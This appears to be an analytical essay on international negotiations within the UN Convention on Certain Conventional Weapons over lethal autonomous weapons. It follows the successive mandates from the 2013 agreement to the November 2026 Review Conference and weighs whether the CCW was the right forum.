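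India added the reference to the "objectives and purposes of the Convention", which tied the discussion to IHL, the CCW's subject. A delegation could cite the phrase to object to long debates about policing or human rights law, both of which mattered to Heyns. A delegation could equally cite it to defend discussing a ban, since the convention exists to prohibit or restrict weapons.

India may not have wanted to narrow the talks. In the First Committee, it had asked for a better understanding of the weapons' humanitarian impact, and in November 2014 its ambassador urged states to go beyond legal questions and consider how the spread of the weapons would affect international security. The phrase also did not stop seven countries, including Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, from bringing up human rights law at the May 2014 meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will (2014).

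Austria and Brazil had also said before the adoption that talks in the CCW should not stop other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting, and the text did not contradict them.

### The chair's report and the extra day

At most CCW meetings, the participants have to agree on the report, so one state can hold up a sentence it dislikes. The Arms Control Association's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) explained that the phrase "under his own responsibility" removed this requirement for the May meeting. Simon-Michel could therefore record that some states wanted a ban, even if others wanted to leave that out.

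The drawback was that his report would commit nobody. A government could dismiss any sentence in it as the chair's own view, and the instruction to reflect the discussions "objectively" left him little room to recommend anything. Simon-Michel told the Association that the report would let the parties take "an informed decision in November 2014" about what to do next. They would need consensus again for that decision, because the mandate covered only one meeting.

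The United States was among those who wanted more time, pressing for as many days as possible to allow "serious, meaningful reflection". A state could support a longer discussion and still oppose a treaty, and the discussion might even postpone one. Human Rights Watch wanted five days to move states toward negotiations, since they had a great deal to get through first.

### Why nobody objected

During the week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Seize the opportunity for action* warned that a single state could block the mandate for talks, though none had said it would. The 117 states parties included Pakistan, which wanted a ban on the weapons, and Britain, which had said it would not support one.

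Pakistan and Britain could both accept the text because it required nothing of them. Pakistan gained a forum that had already banned blinding lasers, a precedent its delegate cited during the meeting. Britain gave up no weapon and did not concede that the law needed changing. For the many governments without a settled view, uncertainty was a reason to meet. Several said that experts should start work because nobody was sure which weapons were at issue.

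The consensus rule probably also reassured the military powers, though this is an inference, since no delegation gave it as a reason. A government that joined the May 2014 talks would keep its veto over any later mandate to negotiate and over any protocol. Governments that wanted this protection had good reason to keep the subject in the CCW, because the alternatives offered less of it. The Human Rights Council can adopt resolutions by majority vote, and Sweden had told it in May 2013 to expect a resolution in 2014 that would take up Heyns's recommendations. States and campaigners could also go outside the UN, as they had over landmines and cluster munitions.

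CCW diplomats had their own interest in opening talks. The Campaign thought they were anxious for the convention not to become as "moribund" as the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that had done no substantive work since 1997. One piece of evidence for this is Australia's statement that the CCW needed to keep demonstrating its relevance and to respond to advances in weapons technology. Discussing a new subject without committing anyone to anything was an easy way to do that.

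Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies how humanitarian causes reach the international agenda, gave more credit to the campaigners. Writing on Duck of Minerva, she took Russia and the United States not blocking the discussion as a sign of the issue's salience and of the Campaign's "tremendous agenda-setting success". The Campaign surely helped put the issue on the agenda. But the lack of a veto is weak evidence of how much governments cared, because blocking a four-day discussion would have brought them bad publicity and gained them almost nothing. Agreement to a negotiating mandate would have been much stronger evidence.

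Carpenter was cautious about what would follow, noting that the CCW had regulated most of the weapons it covered without banning them, and that states with a veto could easily weaken new norms. She expected that campaigners might take their cause elsewhere if the talks went badly. The Campaign had similarly written that it did not matter whether a ban came as a sixth CCW protocol or as a treaty negotiated outside the UN.

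### What Heyns and the Campaign got

The agreement did not include the moratorium Heyns had sought or any other request for states to pause, so governments remained free to develop, test and deploy autonomous weapons before, during and after the May meeting.

His High Level Panel appears never to have met. Brazil had supported it, and Switzerland had proposed that a high-level group examine the issue. But France doubted that the panel was needed, Austria thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong body to set it up, and Germany wanted great care taken over its terms. If the High Commissioner had convened the panel promptly, its report would have been due by June 2014. That month the Council renewed the special rapporteur's mandate for three years, from which Reaching Critical Will concluded only that discussion of autonomous weapons "might continue" there the following year.

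The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty, but states agreed only to hold a meeting where they could discuss one. In *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), the Campaign called the decision "historic" and asked states to come back in November 2014 and agree to negotiate a ban. Speaking for the Campaign at the 2013 meeting, Wareham had described the mandate as "the first step on to a ladder".

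Other campaigners were just as pleased. Human Rights Watch called the decision "a major leap forward", and Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* called it a "landmark move" that brought the world closer to outlawing the weapons. Wareham told the Arms Control Association that "nobody's calling for the status quo", though Britain had told the Human Rights Council in May that existing law was sufficient.

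In its review of the year, the Campaign admitted that on paper the mandate "appears underwhelming and unambitious". It argued that the agreement still mattered because it could have "huge implications" for international law and because a year earlier no government had expressed any concern about the weapons. By 15 November, 44 governments had spoken about them publicly. "Historic" is a fair word for how quickly the subject reached a disarmament forum, but "underwhelming" is more accurate for the text the states parties adopted.

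Human Rights Watch (2014) reminded the next annual meeting that the Campaign's members had "literally cheered" when states agreed to the first mandate. But it complained that delegates were now arguing over whether the following year's talks should last four days or five, and whether to have any documents.

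## What the talks produced from May 2014 to November 2026

### The meeting of May 2014

Simon-Michel chaired the meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and delegates from 87 countries attended. Specialists, including Heyns, spoke in sessions on the technology, ethics, law and military uses of autonomous weapons.

The session on technology included a debate between Arkin and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chaired ICRAC. Arkin argued that soldiers already kill too many civilians and that robots confined to narrow tasks might kill fewer. He would accept a moratorium while researchers investigated this, but opposed a ban. Sharkey replied that no machine could reliably follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. He also warned that nobody could predict what would happen when two sides' autonomous weapons met, because neither side would know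 the other's software. Arkin did not claim that the robots of 2014 could obey the law of war, so the two men mostly disagreed about what engineers would achieve later.

In his report, Simon-Michel recorded wide agreement that IHL applied to these weapons and disagreement about whether a machine could comply with it. Several delegations saw promise in "meaningful human control", which Article 36 had proposed as a test of which weapons are acceptable, while others thought the idea needed more study. He concluded that the meeting had helped form a common understanding but had left important questions open, and that many delegations wanted the talks to continue. Five states called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

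### How the mandate changed

The states parties had to agree on a new mandate each time they wanted to continue.

| Decided in | Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss" questions about the weapons | Informal meeting, four days |
| 2014 | Discuss them again | Informal meeting, five days |
| 2015 | Discuss them, and recommend further work if everyone agreed | Informal meeting, five days |
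| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations | GGE |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | GGE |
| 2023 | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | GGE, ten days a year |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument | GGE, ten days a year |

The informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 each produced a report for the states parties, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 report recommended a formal expert group, and the Review Conference set one up that December. The group's formal status gave it more time, but it could adopt its reports only by consensus, which Simon-Michel's report had not required.

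The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues, and the group met that November instead. By 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and few governments had ever disputed those two.

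At the Review Conference of December 2021, many states wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct. The conference settled on the vague wording "possible measures".

In November 2023 the states parties told the group to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument by consensus, but left open what kind of instrument it would be. An instrument can be any agreed document, from a treaty to a political declaration. This wording allowed delegates to draft possible treaty language while governments that opposed a treaty could say they were not negotiating one.

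The 2023 mandate kept much of the 2013 text. It still referred to "lethal" weapons and still required the group to work in the context of the convention's objectives and purpose. The subject was still "emerging technologies", even in September 2026, when armed drones with some autonomy were already being used in war.

The 2023 mandate also asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft elements a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70 a year later. But the states parties could do little with this support at their annual meeting in November 2025. Three regional groups had failed to find a chair, and Uganda's ambassador agreed in October to take the role on the understanding that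 the meeting would last one day and have no general debate. Reaching Critical Will reported that it lasted 31 minutes.

### The General Assembly

Governments that wanted faster progress also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution by majority vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later, resolution 79/62 set up consultations in New York that countries outside the CCW could join. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the GGE's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, welcomed delegates who were new to the process.

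UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called on states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes an event at which several delegates repeated this appeal. Negotiations had not begun by the autumn of 2026.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports a vote of 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, although the United States had voted for the first resolution three years earlier. The text used the word "negotiations", which the CCW had avoided since 2013, but it mentioned only "an instrument" and so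 committed nobody to a treaty.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts described LAWS in the report as weapons, combined with technological components, that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They left out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

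This description partly settles the hard cases. Under it, an Israeli Harpy sent out to attack whichever radar switches on would seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, at least if the radar has a crew, but a Harpy launched at a known radar at a chosen moment would not.

The experts also listed measures for complying with IHL. Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the target types, duration and area of each operation, and be able to shut a weapon down where feasible. They should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

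The ICRC pointed out that the group had not agreed on any prohibitions and had mainly confirmed general principles of international humanitarian law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support, but the experts dropped it from the final text. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three proposals for the next mandate. The United States wanted a non-binding document. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed moving more slowly towards a protocol.

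| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The United States also asked for three years to write the first version, which weakens its argument about speed.

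Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Some of his reporting from the closed sessions is hearsay, but other accounts support the main points.

Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed words in a diplomatic draft. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Supporters of a treaty then made successive concessions, moving from a protocol to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus,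 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later the text no longer included either.

On 21 November the states parties agreed that the GGE would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will set out how IHL applies to the weapons, suggest measures to help states comply, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet twice in 2027, starting on 1 March.

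The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The change of verb probably matters less than the loss of the word "protocol", which supporters of a treaty had already given up. "Elaborate" can describe the drafting of a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, which it finished in 2024. The vague word "instrument" doesn't rule out a binding result either, since the CCW's 2002 instruction to "negotiate an instrument" led to Protocol V. But at least two military powers now openly oppose a binding result, and either can block one in 2028.

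The states that wanted a treaty had a veto too. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October the coalition had urged governments to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". None of the 98 did so. They may have judged a weak mandate better than leaving the CCW with no mandate on the subject.

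Reactions were mixed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

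The experts' task is larger than it was in 2023, because they must now write the instrument itself and not only its elements. But the states parties, which agreed in 2013 to discuss the weapons, have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### Was the CCW the right forum?

Campaigners argue that the consensus rule let a few states delay regulation while the weapons spread. The events of 2021 and 2026 support the first part of that argument. Both times, many governments wanted to negotiate, but a few refused and the rest had to accept the refusers' terms. The American proposal would have put off even a non-binding text until 2029.

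Evidence that the weapons have spread is incomplete. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which operators could program to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own. Activists say that armies in a few conflicts have used drones able to strike independently, but ABC News found no widespread rollout by November 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

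States can avoid a veto by moving to another forum. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and Løvold concludes that states serious about such a treaty must now look outside the CCW.

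The case for staying is that only a forum that includes the military powers can produce rules they will follow. Japan took this view in 2024, when it told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and that the states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this position by pointing to the October vote, in which Russia, North Korea and the United States opposed even a call for negotiations and China abstained. If these countries stayed out of a treaty, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours did not.

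Other treaties show this is a real risk. A UN conference adopted a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017 without the nuclear powers, and none of them has joined the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined that treaty.

Neither Russia nor the United States blocked the September report, which is the best evidence that the CCW can win concessions from the military powers. Both accepted limits on targets, time and area that no government had agreed to in 2013. But the limits are general and not binding, and an army could claim to observe them while changing very little. Membership in the CCW has not made these governments willing to accept binding rules, and two more years of meetings may not change that.

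The campaigners are right about what caused the delay. They have less evidence that a treaty made outside the CCW would have restrained Russia or the United States, which could have refused to sign. Such a treaty would still have bound the states that joined it, some of which might otherwise buy or build the weapons. It also need not end the talks in Geneva, since most of the states that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 stayed in the CCW.
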